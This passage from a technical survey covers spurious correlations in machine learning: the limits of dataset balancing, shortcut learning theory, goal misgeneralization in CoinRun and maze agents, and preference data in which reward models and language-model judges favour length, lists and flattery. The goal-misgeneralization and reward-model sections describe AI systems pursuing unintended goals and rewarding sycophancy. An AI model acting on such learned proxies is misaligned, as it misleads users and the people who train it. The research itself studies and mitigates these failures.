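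In the second task, the features cause the label. BERT predicted whether shoppers had marked an Amazon review as helpful. A hidden variable influenced both the label and which suffix, "xxxx" or "yyyy", was added to "the" and a few other common words. Schrouff and colleagues describe the drop in accuracy from 65.8% to 57.4% as a major drawback of balancing. But each model was tested on its own training distribution, where the model trained without balancing could use the suffixes to predict the label. On the suppressed test, balancing raised both average and worst-group accuracy. The better evidence of a drawback is that another method, described below, did better without balancing.

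The third task adds a green cross at the top left or top right of the digits, and its position was correlated with the label. Schrouff and colleagues balanced the label against the colour only. The network still used the cross, so its accuracy fell when the cross stopped predicting the label. This is another case of several spurious features, and a developer with labels for the cross could balance it too.

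In the fourth task, the colour of the noise depends on both the label and a coin flip. The noise is blue if the digit is large or the coin comes up heads, and red otherwise. The coin is independent of the label, so the data are balanced with respect to the coin, but the colour still predicts the digit. Red guarantees a small digit, and blue means a large one two thirds of the time. In the suppressed test, where the colour is unrelated to the digit, the network got essentially every image in one group wrong, presumably the large digits with red noise. Balancing the colour instead of the coin would not have helped, because the training set has no large red digits to keep. Schrouff and colleagues suggest the colour of a bear's fur as a natural example, since it depends on both the animal and its surroundings.

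They also proved that balancing is enough for a perfect learner if two conditions hold. Among examples with the same label, the core features must be independent of the spurious factor. Among examples with the same value of the spurious factor, all the other features must be independent of the label and the core features. The coloured noise meets both conditions. The reviews violate the first, and the cross and the mixed colour violate the second. The conditions are not necessary, so balancing may still work when they fail.

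### A mixed feature with no missing combinations

Mixed features can mislead a model even when the training data contain every combination. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, give an example in which the input consists of two numbers:

x₁ = y − z + noise

x₂ = y + z + noise

Here y is the quantity to predict and z is the spurious factor. Adding the two numbers cancels z and leaves 2y plus noise. But suppose the noise has variance 1.5 in x₁ and only 0.5 in x₂. The second number is then more reliable, and a learner gains accuracy by giving it more weight. If y has variance 1, and z has variance 0.5 and is independent of y, least-squares regression gives

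prediction = 0.261x₁ + 0.435x₂ = 0.696y + 0.174z + noise.

The prediction rises with z, although z alone does not help predict y in these data. The next table compares the mean squared error of this rule with that of a rule that uses only x₁ + x₂, for different relationships between z and y at test time. Always predicting the average of y would give an error of 1.

| Test data | Least squares on balanced data | Sum only |
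|---|---|---|
| z unrelated to y | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| z = −y + noise | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| z = −2y + noise | 0.64 | 0.33 |

The rule that relies on z is slightly better on balanced data, so a perfect learner will choose it however much balanced data it has. Puli and colleagues therefore balance the data and then look for a representation of the input such that, once a model has it, z gives no further information about y. The sum is one such representation. They proved that predicting from any such representation is at least as good as ignoring the input, however the relationship between y and z changes.

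### Balancing is not the same as cutting the link

For the digits with coloured noise, balancing removes the arrow that connects the label with the spurious feature, which is how developers often think of it. But when the features cause the label, balancing can create new correlations, as an invented example shows.

Suppose two websites each publish 100 clear reviews and 100 unclear ones. Readers of site A are generous and mark 90 of the clear reviews and 50 of the unclear ones as helpful. Readers of site B mark only 50 of the clear reviews and 10 of the unclear ones as helpful. A developer wants to predict helpfulness from clarity, so she treats the site as a spurious feature and cuts each combination of site and helpfulness label to 60 reviews.

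| Group | Clear, before | Unclear, before | Clear, after | Unclear, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site A, helpful | 90 | 50 | 39 | 21 |
| Site A, not helpful | 10 | 50 | 10 | 50 |
| Site B, helpful | 50 | 10 | 50 | 10 |
| Site B, not helpful | 50 | 90 | 21 | 39 |

The site no longer predicts the label. But clear reviews, which were equally common on both sites, now make up 41% of the remaining reviews on site A and 59% on site B. This is because the developer kept all of site A's unhelpful reviews, which are mostly unclear, and discarded more than half of its helpful ones.

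A model that receives the site as an input can also still use it to predict helpfulness. Among the clear reviews left after balancing, 79% from site A and 70% from site B are helpful. Among the unclear ones, 30% and 21% are. For equally clear reviews, a perfect learner would still predict a chance of being helpful about nine points higher on site A, compared with 40 points higher before balancing. This gap would not exist if the readers of both sites had been equally generous.

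Schrouff and colleagues proved that balanced data may lack the independences that cutting the link would produce, and confirmed this in a simulation. After balancing, a test found no significant dependence between the label and the spurious factor (p = 0.34), but it found clear dependence between the core feature and the spurious factor (p < 0.0001), which had been independent before. In the Amazon experiment, the remaining reliance was small. For reviews with the same label, the model's average output differed by 0.06 between the two kinds of mark, compared with 0.54 when only the labels were balanced.

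### Adding a penalty to balanced data

The new correlation matters more if the developer also uses regularisation to discourage reliance on the spurious feature. One kind adds a penalty to the loss when the distribution of the model's outputs varies with that feature. In the original website data, a classifier that used only clarity would incur no penalty, because clarity is equally common on both sites. Clarity is no longer equally common on both sites in the balanced data, so the penalty would discourage the classifier from using the core feature.

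The Amazon reviews showed this pattern. With a medium or strong penalty and no joint balancing, BERT's accuracy hardly depended on how the marks were correlated with the label in the test data. With balancing and a medium penalty, accuracy depended more on that correlation and was lower across the tests than with a similar penalty on the unbalanced data. Schrouff and colleagues therefore recommend the penalty alone for tasks of this kind.

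For the digits, a penalty that compares only images with the same label markedly improved worst-group accuracy on the mixed colours. When the images also contained a cross, the penalty reduced worst-group accuracy to chance, probably because the network then relied on the cross alone.

Real datasets rarely come with a causal graph, and Alloula and colleagues note that causal frameworks are difficult to apply in practice. Schrouff and colleagues tried to infer the cause of the failures on CelebA from the failures themselves. Balancing hair colour against gender raised worst-group accuracy from 31.4% to 67.4%, still far below the average of 83.9%. Pretraining the network raised worst-group accuracy only to 72.6%, which suggested that poor internal features were not the main problem. A penalty on the original data lowered it to 14.6%, much as it had with the cross. They concluded that some other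 factor was probably correlated with hair colour, but they didn't find a strong candidate among CelebA's other labelled attributes. This diagnosis is tentative, partly because the 14.6% varied widely between training runs.

### Features that are needed but not sufficient

Ignoring the spurious feature, as the ideal model has done so far, is often the wrong aim in language tasks. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) distinguishes features that are irrelevant to the label from features that are necessary but insufficient. A director's name in a film review is irrelevant, because replacing it leaves the sentiment unchanged. The word "not" is necessary but insufficient, because removing it may well change the label, but its presence alone doesn't make a sentence pair a contradiction.

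They define two probabilities for a feature and a label:

- **Probability of necessity:** the chance that the label would change if something else replaced the feature in an example that has both.
- **Probability of sufficiency:** the chance that adding the feature would produce the label in an example that has neither.

An irrelevant feature scores low on both necessity and sufficiency, while negation scores high on necessity and low on sufficiency. To estimate necessity, Joshi and colleagues had a language model replace the feature in 20 sampled sentence pairs, then labelled the results themselves. They estimated 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for word overlap between the two sentences and 0 for added punctuation. The figures are rough because the sample is tiny, but punctuation scored far below the other two.

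They then tested what balancing does to each kind of feature in MultiNLI. For the irrelevant feature, they added "!!" to some of the second sentences. For word overlap, they used one group of pairs in which more than 80% of the words in the second sentence also occur in the first, and another in which fewer than 20% do. They made the labels equally common within each group, trained RoBERTa on one group and tested it on both.

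The model did about as well on the punctuation group it had not seen in training. But models trained on pairs with high word overlap did poorly on low-overlap pairs, especially entailments, even though overlap had not predicted the label in training. Joshi and colleagues suggest that the two groups call for different knowledge. A high-overlap pair may require only knowing that "the whole week" means the same as "the entire week", while a low-overlap pair may require knowing that northern Canada is cold.

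This is a severe test, since each model was trained on only one of the groups. Developers who balance a dataset normally keep both, and the experiment doesn't show that a model trained on both would fail. But it shows that groups with equal label frequencies can still differ in content. A model may need more examples of a difficult combination even when the labels are balanced.

Necessary features also make it harder to measure whether balancing has worked. After subsampling, the punctuation was much harder to read from RoBERTa's internal representation (a score of 10.2, down from 47.6), but word overlap was about as easy to read as before (3.6, compared with 3.5). When Joshi and colleagues removed word overlap from the representation, accuracy on the minority group fell sharply. A model that understands "not good" has to represent the "not", so finding it in the representation doesn't mean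 that balancing has failed.

Tests of behaviour have a similar problem. RoBERTa correctly classified 93.6% of the high-overlap pairs from MultiNLI that were not entailments, but only 56.2% of those in HANS, a test set built to expose reliance on overlap. HANS also contains constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, such as certain passives, so unfamiliar grammar may account for some of the errors.

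### Combining data from several hospitals

Merging datasets can create a spurious correlation. Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, studied this with chest X-rays from four hospital datasets and nine diagnostic labels. In each of 108 settings, they trained one network on images from one hospital and another on images from two hospitals, then tested both networks on both hospitals. The four groups were the positive and negative cases at each hospital.

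Adding the second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 settings, even though the test included images from that hospital. The hospitals had different rates of disease, so in the merged data the hospital helped predict the diagnosis. Pneumonia, for example, appeared in 6.8% of the images in one dataset and 1.3% in another. Networks can also easily identify the hospital. One network could tell two of the datasets from the other two with 99.6% accuracy from a patch of 8 × 8 pixels. In 37 of the 47 settings, accuracy rose in the groups where guessing from the hospital gives the right answer and fell in the others, as we would expect if the networks relied on the hospital.

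Compton and colleagues then discarded negative images from the hospital with the lower disease rate until the rates matched. This improved worst-group accuracy in 45 of the 47 settings where adding data had hurt, but in 12 of those 45 the network trained on a single hospital was still at least as good. Balancing reduced worst-group accuracy in 26 of the 61 settings where adding data had helped, probably because it discarded useful images.

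They checked this explanation by holding the size of the training set fixed. Two-hospital data then did worse than one-hospital data in 51% of settings without balancing and in 16% with it, so most of the harm from merging seems to come from the correlation. When size was not held fixed, balanced data from two hospitals did worse in 27% of settings. Losing images therefore explains some of the remaining failures, but not all.

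Balancing failed most often for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. The hospital was also hardest to identify from the networks' internal features for this condition, with 93% accuracy instead of 99%. Compton and colleagues connect this with Puli and colleagues' theory that balancing can fail when the input does not fully reveal the spurious factor. The result fits the theory, but it is weak evidence because it comes from only one of nine conditions.

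Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, offer another explanation for why merging data can make a model worse. More examples improve a model, but a new source can also make the training data less like the test data. This can't fully explain the X-ray results, because adding the second hospital's data made the training data *more* like the test data.

Raising a group's share of the data is not a reliable remedy either. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, started with 1,000 intensive-care patients from one hospital and added 1,000 from another, drawing on 12 hospitals in all. They found no significant relationship between the change in an ethnic group's share of the training data and the change in accuracy for that group. Accuracy was more closely related to the gap between how often the model predicted the outcome in a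 group and how often the outcome occurred. Part of that relationship is arithmetic, since a model's error rate cannot be smaller than this gap. The relationship is still a reason to check how often the outcome occurs in a new data source, as well as which groups the source contains.

### The argument against balancing everything

Balancing one feature may leave others unbalanced. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argue in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* that balancing all of them cannot work for language. They start from an earlier proposal that no single word in a dataset should predict the label, because context can reverse the effect of any word.

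Their first objection is that balancing single words isn't enough. For example, a training set might label "very good" and "not bad" as positive, and "very bad" and "not good" as negative. Each word appears once with each label, but a model can still memorise the pairs without learning what "not" does. If it has learned that "very good" is always positive, it will misclassify "not very good". The remedy would be to balance pairs of words as well, then longer combinations.

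Schwartz and Stanovsky's second objection is that this process eventually removes everything worth learning. For example, the XOR function outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Neither input predicts the output alone, but the pair determines it. To balance the pairs, a developer would have to add every pair again with the wrong output, which would leave nothing to learn. Similarly, if a dataset is balanced for every combination of words up to the length of its longest document, the text contains no information about the labels. They leave open whether some intermediate amount of balancing would remove all the spurious correlations and keep the useful signal.

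Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that such a dataset would be desirable. When people lack context, they rely on defaults, such as assuming that someone who receives a gift is happy or that an elephant is taller than a zebra, although exceptions to both are easy to imagine. A model trained only on data without these regularities would have no defaults to use when context is missing. Schwartz and Stanovsky would rather give models richer contexts, let them abstain or ask when they are unsure, and fine-tune them on fewer examples.

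### The case for balancing known features

These objections apply to removing every correlation. Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that balancing can remove some spurious correlations and improve generalisation. They also exempt social biases, such as associations between gender and occupation, from their argument about defaults, because developers have good reason not to want a default there.

Balancing one known feature doesn't pose quite the same dilemma between balancing too little and too much. In the XOR example, balancing destroys the signal because the two inputs together are the core feature. But the colour of the noise above a digit doesn't affect whether the digit is large or small, so balancing colour loses information about the digit only when images are discarded. Other correlations remain, but removing a strong one can still be worthwhile. In the X-ray experiments, doing so prevented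 most of the losses from merging hospitals when the amount of data was held fixed.

The argument from defaults is also weaker for fine-tuning. A pretrained model has already learned a lot about gifts and elephants from other text, and balancing a small task-specific dataset doesn't necessarily erase that knowledge. Some defaults are also useful only locally. One hospital's disease rate, for example, would skew a detector's predictions at another hospital.

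The case for balancing is weakest for features such as negation, which the model has to use in combination with others. Balancing the labels among sentences with "not" can stop the word from predicting one label, but the model still has to learn how "not" changes the meaning of what follows. Joshi and colleagues conclude that this may take more examples of the rare combinations or a larger model. Schwartz and Stanovsky, who are much more sceptical of balancing, also recommend collecting more text with negation, sarcasm and metaphor.

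## How far the correlation must fall before the model changes

Balancing completely removes the correlation with a known feature. Developers often can't balance the data, because counterexamples are scarce or nobody has labelled the feature, so they need to know how a model's reliance on the feature changes as the share of counterexamples rises from zero to a few per cent and beyond.

### No counterexamples at all

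Without any counterexamples there is nothing to subsample, and the learner's inductive bias decides which feature the model uses.

In August 2026, researchers measured this bias in Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. They fine-tuned it to separate Spanish passages of code from English passages of prose, then tested it on Spanish prose and English code. The model sorted the new passages by language rather than by whether they contained code. The researchers repeated the test with 663 pairs drawn from 37 features. They gave each feature a strength, similar to a chess rating, so that the difference between two strengths predicts how firmly the model follows one feature over the other. When they fitted the strengths without a given pair, they could still predict which of its two features the model would follow 92.4% of the time.

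Language was one of the strongest features, while lying, harmful advice and sycophancy were among the weakest. A lie detector trained on lies that all share some quirk of style might therefore learn to detect the quirk. Naming the intended feature in the prompt usually moved the fine-tuned model towards it. A single strength score for each feature doesn't fully predict which one the model learns, though. When confident passages were happy and hedged ones sad, the model learned mood, but when the pairing was reversed it learned confidence. AI tools did most of the coding without detailed human review, so the individual figures are provisional.

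Another option is to learn several rules and choose between them later. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, do this with the help of unlabelled data from the new setting:

1. Train two classifiers that share one network, and require both to fit the labelled data.
2. Find the unlabelled images on which the two are most likely to disagree.
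3. Train them to disagree more confidently on those images, while still fitting the labelled data.
4. Use a few labelled examples from the new setting to pick the classifier that follows the intended rule.

On Waterbirds, one classifier should follow the bird and the other the background. The method needs an assumption about how often the two rules disagree in the new data, which Daniels and colleagues call the mix rate. An earlier method by Lee, Yao and Finn works best if the two features are independent there, and D-BAT if they always disagree. ACE needs only a lower bound on the mix rate. In tests on six datasets without labelled counterexamples, a bound of 10% gave the best results when the true rate was 10%. A bound of 50% was best at true rates of 50% and above, but did poorly below that.

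Daniels and colleagues also tried the methods on the ordinary version of Waterbirds, where 5% of the labelled images are counterexamples.

| Method | Average accuracy on birds | Average accuracy on backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy on birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7 | 63.1 | 51.1 |
| ACE, bound of 10% | 88.9 | 74.0 | 53.9 |
| Lee, Yao and Finn's method | 91.0 | 72.9 | 67.7 |
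| ACE, bound of 50% | 92.8 | 90.7 | 70.9 |

ACE separated the two rules well, but its worst-group accuracy is far below the 89.1% that Idrissi and colleagues got from group subsampling. When labelled counterexamples exist, using them directly seems to work better. ACE still needs counterexamples in the unlabelled data, and its two classifiers may differ on an irrelevant third feature.

### Why the shortcut can survive counterexamples

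Once there are counterexamples, a classifier that uses only the spurious feature makes training errors. One might expect ordinary training to switch to the core feature, especially if that feature is always right. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, found that it may not. Each of their inputs has 300 numbers:

x = (10z, y, noise₁, …, noise₂₉₈)

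The label y is +1 or −1. The spurious feature z equals y in 90% of the training examples, while a second feature gives the correct label in all of them. A linear model trained on 1,000 examples classified all of them correctly but scored below 40% on a reversed test, where z equals y only 10% of the time. It got about 90% of new examples right when z matched the label and about 30% when it didn't, compared with 50% for random guessing.

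The reason is again that logistic regression approaches the maximum-margin classifier, which has the smallest weights that give every training example a margin (its label times the model's score) of at least 1. To see why this favours the shortcut, take an invented case with ten counterexamples and 1,000 noise features, and compare two classifiers:

- **Core feature only.** A weight of 1 on the core feature gives every example a margin of 1. The squared size of the weights is 1.
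- **Spurious feature plus memorisation.** The spurious feature is ten times as large, so a weight of 0.1 is enough to give the matching examples a margin of 1. The counterexamples get −1, and each needs another +2 from its own noise. The squared length of 1,000 noise values is about 1,000, so adding 2/1,000 times those values to the weights supplies the +2. This adds about 4/1,000 to the squared size. The total is 0.01 + 10 × 0.004 = 0.05.

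The second classifier has a much smaller squared size, so training favours it. Memorising one example slightly disturbs the scores of the others, and correcting for this raises the total but leaves it well below 1. Memorising each additional counterexample adds to the total, so the shortcut loses its advantage as counterexamples accumulate.

Puli and colleagues proved more generally that the maximum-margin classifier depends more on the spurious feature than on the core one if counterexamples make up less than a tenth of the data, there are enough noise features relative to counterexamples, and the spurious feature is large enough. Memorisation also explained why reweighting fails in large models, but the model here has only 300 weights for 1,000 examples.

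Puli and colleagues' remedy is to aim for equal margins instead of large ones. A classifier that uses only the core feature gives every example the same margin, while one that relies on the spurious feature tends to give matching examples larger margins than counterexamples. They proved that in this task, with fewer weights than examples, the only linear classifier with equal margins on all training examples is the one that ignores both the spurious feature and the noise.

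They therefore designed losses that fall as the margin grows, up to a threshold, and then rise again. Ordinary loss keeps falling as margins grow, however uneven they are. On several image and language tasks, the new losses did as well as or better than two-stage methods such as Just Train Twice, and they always beat ordinary training when no group labels were available, even for validation. The proof doesn't cover networks with more weights than examples, since many different rules could then produce equal margins. The approach also assumes that the core feature determines the label perfectly, which is reasonable for recognising birds but not for predicting which patients will recover.

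### Features that are learned first

The size of the spurious feature in that example stands in for how easily a model picks it up. Fazla and Hashemi analysed how this ease interacts with the strength of the correlation. In a simplified model of a network, they proved that the spurious feature is learned faster than the core feature early in training if

β_s(2α − 1) > β_c,

where β_s and β_c are the strengths of the spurious and core features and α is the share of examples in which the spurious feature matches the label. If α is 95%, the spurious feature has to be only about 1.1 times as strong as the core feature. At 80% it has to be 1.7 times as strong, and at 60% five times. There is thus no single share of counterexamples that works for every task. A very easy spurious feature can still come first when the correlation is weak.

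Learning one feature first can also delay learning another. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) studied a two-layer network whose inputs are long strings of +1s and −1s. The label is the XOR of the first two values. The third value is the spurious feature, which matches the label in all but a share λ of the examples. The remaining values are noise.

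The network learns the spurious feature sooner because that feature predicts the label by itself. The network's dependence on it grows exponentially, and the network soon fits the majority examples with confidence. Their loss is then so small that they hardly affect the weights. This also slows learning of the core feature, XOR, which those examples would have helped to teach. LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that if counterexamples are rare enough that λ shrinks towards zero as the inputs get longer, accuracy approaches 100% on the majority group and 0% on the minority group, even with enough data to learn XOR if the spurious feature were absent.

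If λ stays fixed, the counterexamples eventually push back. In an idealised model with a single neuron, dependence on the spurious feature levels off when the margin on majority examples reaches

γ = log((1 − λ)/λ).

At this point the network's confidence in the spurious feature exactly matches the strength of the correlation. The core feature then grows at the rate 2λ(1 − λ)γ until it overtakes the spurious one. The next table applies these formulas to a core feature with a starting weight of 0.01. Time is the number of training steps multiplied by the learning rate.

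| Share of counterexamples | Growth rate of core feature | Time until it overtakes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.40 | 13 |
| 1% | 0.091 | 59 |
| 0.1% | 0.014 | 404 |

In this idealised case, fewer counterexamples delay learning of the core feature but don't prevent it. A developer who stops training early may therefore mistake a long delay for a sharp threshold.

Simulations of a full network were partly consistent with this. With 10% counterexamples, the spurious feature dominated throughout one run, but with a large enough share the network learned XOR and classified both groups perfectly. Even then, some neurons still responded to the spurious feature while others responded to XOR, with little overlap between the two sets.

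### CoinRun

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards. CoinRun is a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of each level and has to reach a coin while avoiding monsters and other obstacles. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 levels in which the coin was always at the far right. The only reward was 10 for collecting the coin. When they then put the coin in random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

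An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes hit it by accident, so the raw success rate is misleading. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It collected the coin in 59.1% of them, while an untrained program that only moved and jumped to the right collected it in 55.5%. The trained agent may have done slightly better because it was better at staying alive.

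Langosco and colleagues then varied the share of training levels with randomly placed coins. They counted how often an agent missed the coin but reached the end of a test level, and compared this with how often it would have missed an invisible coin. Agents trained without randomly placed coins missed the coin slightly less often than this baseline, so the coin may have influenced them somewhat. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failures, and higher shares reduced them further.

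*Goal Misgeneralization*, a separate study, repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm and network. An agent trained with the coin at the end of each level earned almost the same reward when the coin was invisible, so it hardly relied on seeing the coin. An agent trained with the coin placed at random in the rightmost 20% of each level learned to collect coins anywhere in the level, including far to the left, where none had appeared in training.

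In the first experiment, a few levels had coins anywhere, while in the second, many levels had coins slightly out of place. The researchers placed coins in steps of 10% of the level's length, so with a 20% range about two thirds of the coins were not at the very end. The second result is stronger evidence of extrapolation because the test positions lay outside the training range.

An agent can still learn more than one candidate goal without such levels. Armstrong and colleagues applied an earlier version of ACE to CoinRun. Their agent trained on levels with the coin at the right, then explored 50 levels with the coin elsewhere and received no rewards in them. ACE produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for collecting the coin. A person could choose between them by looking at one picture for each.

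After this choice and some further training on the chosen reward function, the agent collected the coin in 71.7% of levels. An agent that pursued the average of the two candidate reward functions, with no human choice, collected it in 65.4%. Both had an advantage over the standard agent because they trained on levels like those in the test. But the ACE agent also turned back for coins it had passed, which an agent whose only goal was to go right would not do.

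### The agent and its own value estimates

Even when the coin's position is fixed, the training data are consistent with more than two rules. Langosco and colleagues' agents had an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow from each situation. The critic gave high values to the end of the level, and whether a coin was visible made no clear difference.

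Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the actor reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. If it had followed the critic, it would have stopped at the wall, where the critic's estimate was highest. The critic had apparently learned to value the wall and the actor to move right, although both had learned from the same levels. Someone who checked only the critic would have mispredicted what the agent would do.

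### Cheese in a maze

A maze game gave a less encouraging result than CoinRun. A mouse must find cheese, which in training was always in the upper right corner. When Langosco and colleagues put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. They then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, enlarging that region from size 1 to 16. As the region grew, the mouse performed better with cheese anywhere in the maze, but it kept using location until the region was quite large.

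Changing the cheese's position in training did not remove reliance on position as easily as changing the coin's did. One possible reason is that when the region is small, going to the corner still brings the mouse close to the cheese, so the mouse loses little by following the wrong rule. If so, the share of counterexamples may matter less than how badly the wrong rule performs on each one.

In another version of the maze, the mouse learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. When it had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem in the test, it went to the gem 89% of the time. The agent could have learned whether shape or colour mattered only from levels with lines of other colours or yellow objects of other shapes. Moving the objects around would not have helped, because their location was already random in training.

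### Making rare levels count

Training with 2% random coins helped, but whether a handful of counterexamples is enough depends on the task. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) found this when they tested smaller shares in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They call a level "distinguishing" if an agent can pursue the wrong goal perfectly there and still do badly at the right one. In the maze, most levels with the cheese away from the corner are distinguishing.

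They first trained agents on random levels, a fixed share of which were distinguishing levels. In two games, a maze with cheese usually in the corner and a game where the agent collects keys to open chests, the agents pursued the wrong goal unless that share was around 10%. In a third game, where the cheese usually sat on a dish, 1% was enough to prevent this.

Rare distinguishing levels may have no effect on which goal the agent learns. If rewards are scaled so that the best possible total in any level is at most 1, and a share *a* of the levels are distinguishing, an agent that always pursues the wrong goal loses at most *a* on average. Training never finds the exact optimum, so suppose it stops within ε of the best average. If *a* is no larger than ε, training could stop at the agent with the wrong goal. The theorem shows only that this is possible, and whether it happens depends on the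 learner's bias.

Minimax regret training optimizes for the worst case instead of the average. An agent's regret in a level is the best achievable reward minus the reward it gets. While the agent learns, a second process, the adversary, searches for levels with high regret and trains the agent on them.

For example, suppose that 1% of levels are distinguishing and the agent solves all the others. If the adversary samples 10,000 levels and keeps the 100 with the highest regret, it will keep mainly distinguishing levels, and their share of the training data will rise from 1% to nearly 100% without anyone labelling them. Once the agent learns to go to the cheese, regret on these levels falls and other levels replace them. Just Train Twice uses errors similarly, but collects them only once.

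In theory this solves the problem. The agent can see which level it is in, so a perfect agent has no regret in any level. An agent within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret therefore loses at most ε in any mixture of levels, including a new mixture. This assumes that the adversary can find or produce the relevant levels and that the reward is correct in them.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried two kinds of adversary. One could only replay levels it had already sampled, and the other could also edit them to create similar ones. In the game where the cheese was usually in the corner, every version led to the intended behaviour when 1% of levels were distinguishing. The editing adversary with exact regret values was robust in all three games at every nonzero share they tried, down to 0.001%. With no distinguishing levels, it worked only if its edits could create some.

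Regret can rarely be calculated exactly, because that requires knowing the best possible reward. In practice, it is estimated using the highest reward the agent has received in a level. In the game with keys and chests, agents seldom did well in the distinguishing levels by chance, so the estimate was too low there, and the editing adversary did worse than ordinary random training. Regret-based training can therefore miss the levels that matter most if the agent never happens to do well in them.

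### Fine-tuning at 10% and 90%

For language models, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, compared just two shares. In each task, a misleading pattern appeared in either 10% or 90% of the training examples. They fine-tuned Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters by three methods:

- **Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** trains the model to reproduce the correct answers.
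- **Direct preference optimisation (DPO)** trains it to make a correct answer more likely relative to an incorrect one.
- **Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO)** also uses good and bad answers, but doesn't need them in pairs.

The next table gives accuracy averaged over the three models. Each cell lists accuracy with the pattern in 10% of examples, then in 90%.

| Task and pattern | SFT | DPO | KTO |
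|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic: correct solutions contain certain words | 55.1 → 56.7 | 77.5 → 78.1 | 80.2 → 80.7 |
| Arithmetic: all answers lie between 1 and 5 | 53.8 → 64.3 | 78.7 → 77.9 | 80.0 → 75.1 |
| Questions on a text: correct answers contain certain words | 46.6 → 46.9 | 30.5 → 30.7 | 31.1 → 30.6 |
| Questions on a text: correct answers contain a date | 39.9 → 42.3 | 31.1 → 30.2 | 30.4 → 31.7 |
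| Questions on a text: answers come late in the text | 43.9 → 32.0 | 30.5 → 30.1 | 30.2 → 29.0 |
| Questions on a text: the preferred reply is "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8 | 30.9 → 28.4 | 30.7 → 20.0 |
| Instructions: correct responses use only three words | 38.5 → 32.9 | 40.1 → 37.1 | 38.4 → 39.9 |

Lowering the share from 90% to 10% made a large difference in only a few cases, most clearly on the task that taught models to reply "no answer", where SFT's score rose from 10.8% to 46.5%. For added words and dates, the change was at most 2.4 points with any method. On arithmetic, SFT did better when 90% of the answers were between 1 and 5 than when 10% were. On two other instruction tasks, accuracy was so low at both shares that the comparison is not very informative.

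The models may still have relied on the words and dates despite these results. A model that has learned to add an unnecessary date can still answer the question correctly, so accuracy would not reveal this behaviour. Measuring reliance would require counting how often the models added unnecessary dates. Replying "no answer" directly prevents a correct answer, which may be why it had such a large effect.

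Shuieh and colleagues conclude that DPO and KTO are relatively robust in arithmetic, while SFT does better at answering questions about a text. But they trained SFT for three passes through the data, and DPO and KTO for only one, at learning rates four to seven times lower. DPO and KTO may have been less sensitive to the pattern because they changed the models less.

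## Preference data for language models

Developers train language models partly on annotators' judgements about which of two responses is better. These judgements are spuriously correlated with features such as length and formatting.

### Preference pairs, reward models and DPO

A preference pair consists of a prompt x, two responses and a label showing which response was preferred. The label may come from a person, another language model or an indirect signal such as upvotes on a website.

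In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first use these pairs to train a reward model, which gives each response y a score R(x, y). The usual assumption is that the chance of an annotator preferring y₁ to y₂ depends on the difference between their scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The margin m is the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's, and training minimises −log σ(m). The language model then generates responses, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A penalty keeps the model close to its starting point.

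DPO, one of the methods in Shuieh and colleagues' comparison, uses the same loss without a separate reward model. The score of a response is β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), where π(y|x) is the probability that the model being trained gives response y to prompt x, π_ref(y|x) is the same probability for the starting model, and β controls how closely the trained model stays to the starting model.

### How length, lists and flattery come to predict preference

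Longer responses often contain more information, so annotators tend to prefer them. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found that the longer response was preferred in 55.7% of pairs in WebGPT (long answers to questions, judged by people), 59.6% in Stack (answers to technical questions, judged by upvotes) and 63.1% in RLCD (conversations in which a language model was prompted to write better and worse replies).

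*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya et al., 2025) examined 2,500 pairs from the training data of several widely used reward models. When only one response in a pair was formatted as a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. Flattery can become correlated with preference in the same way if annotators favour responses that agree with them.

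Bharadwaj and colleagues measured how much reward models rely on particular features by having a language model rewrite responses to strengthen one feature while keeping the rest much the same. They then compared the reward models' choices between the two versions with those of human judges. The correlation between a feature's presence and the choice, averaged over length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness, was +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for the humans. The reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases.

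The gap between models and people varied a lot by feature, though. Reward models and people both strongly preferred lists, and their choices differed on only about one pair in eight. Reward models favoured flattery slightly less than people did, but commercial language models used as judges chose the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

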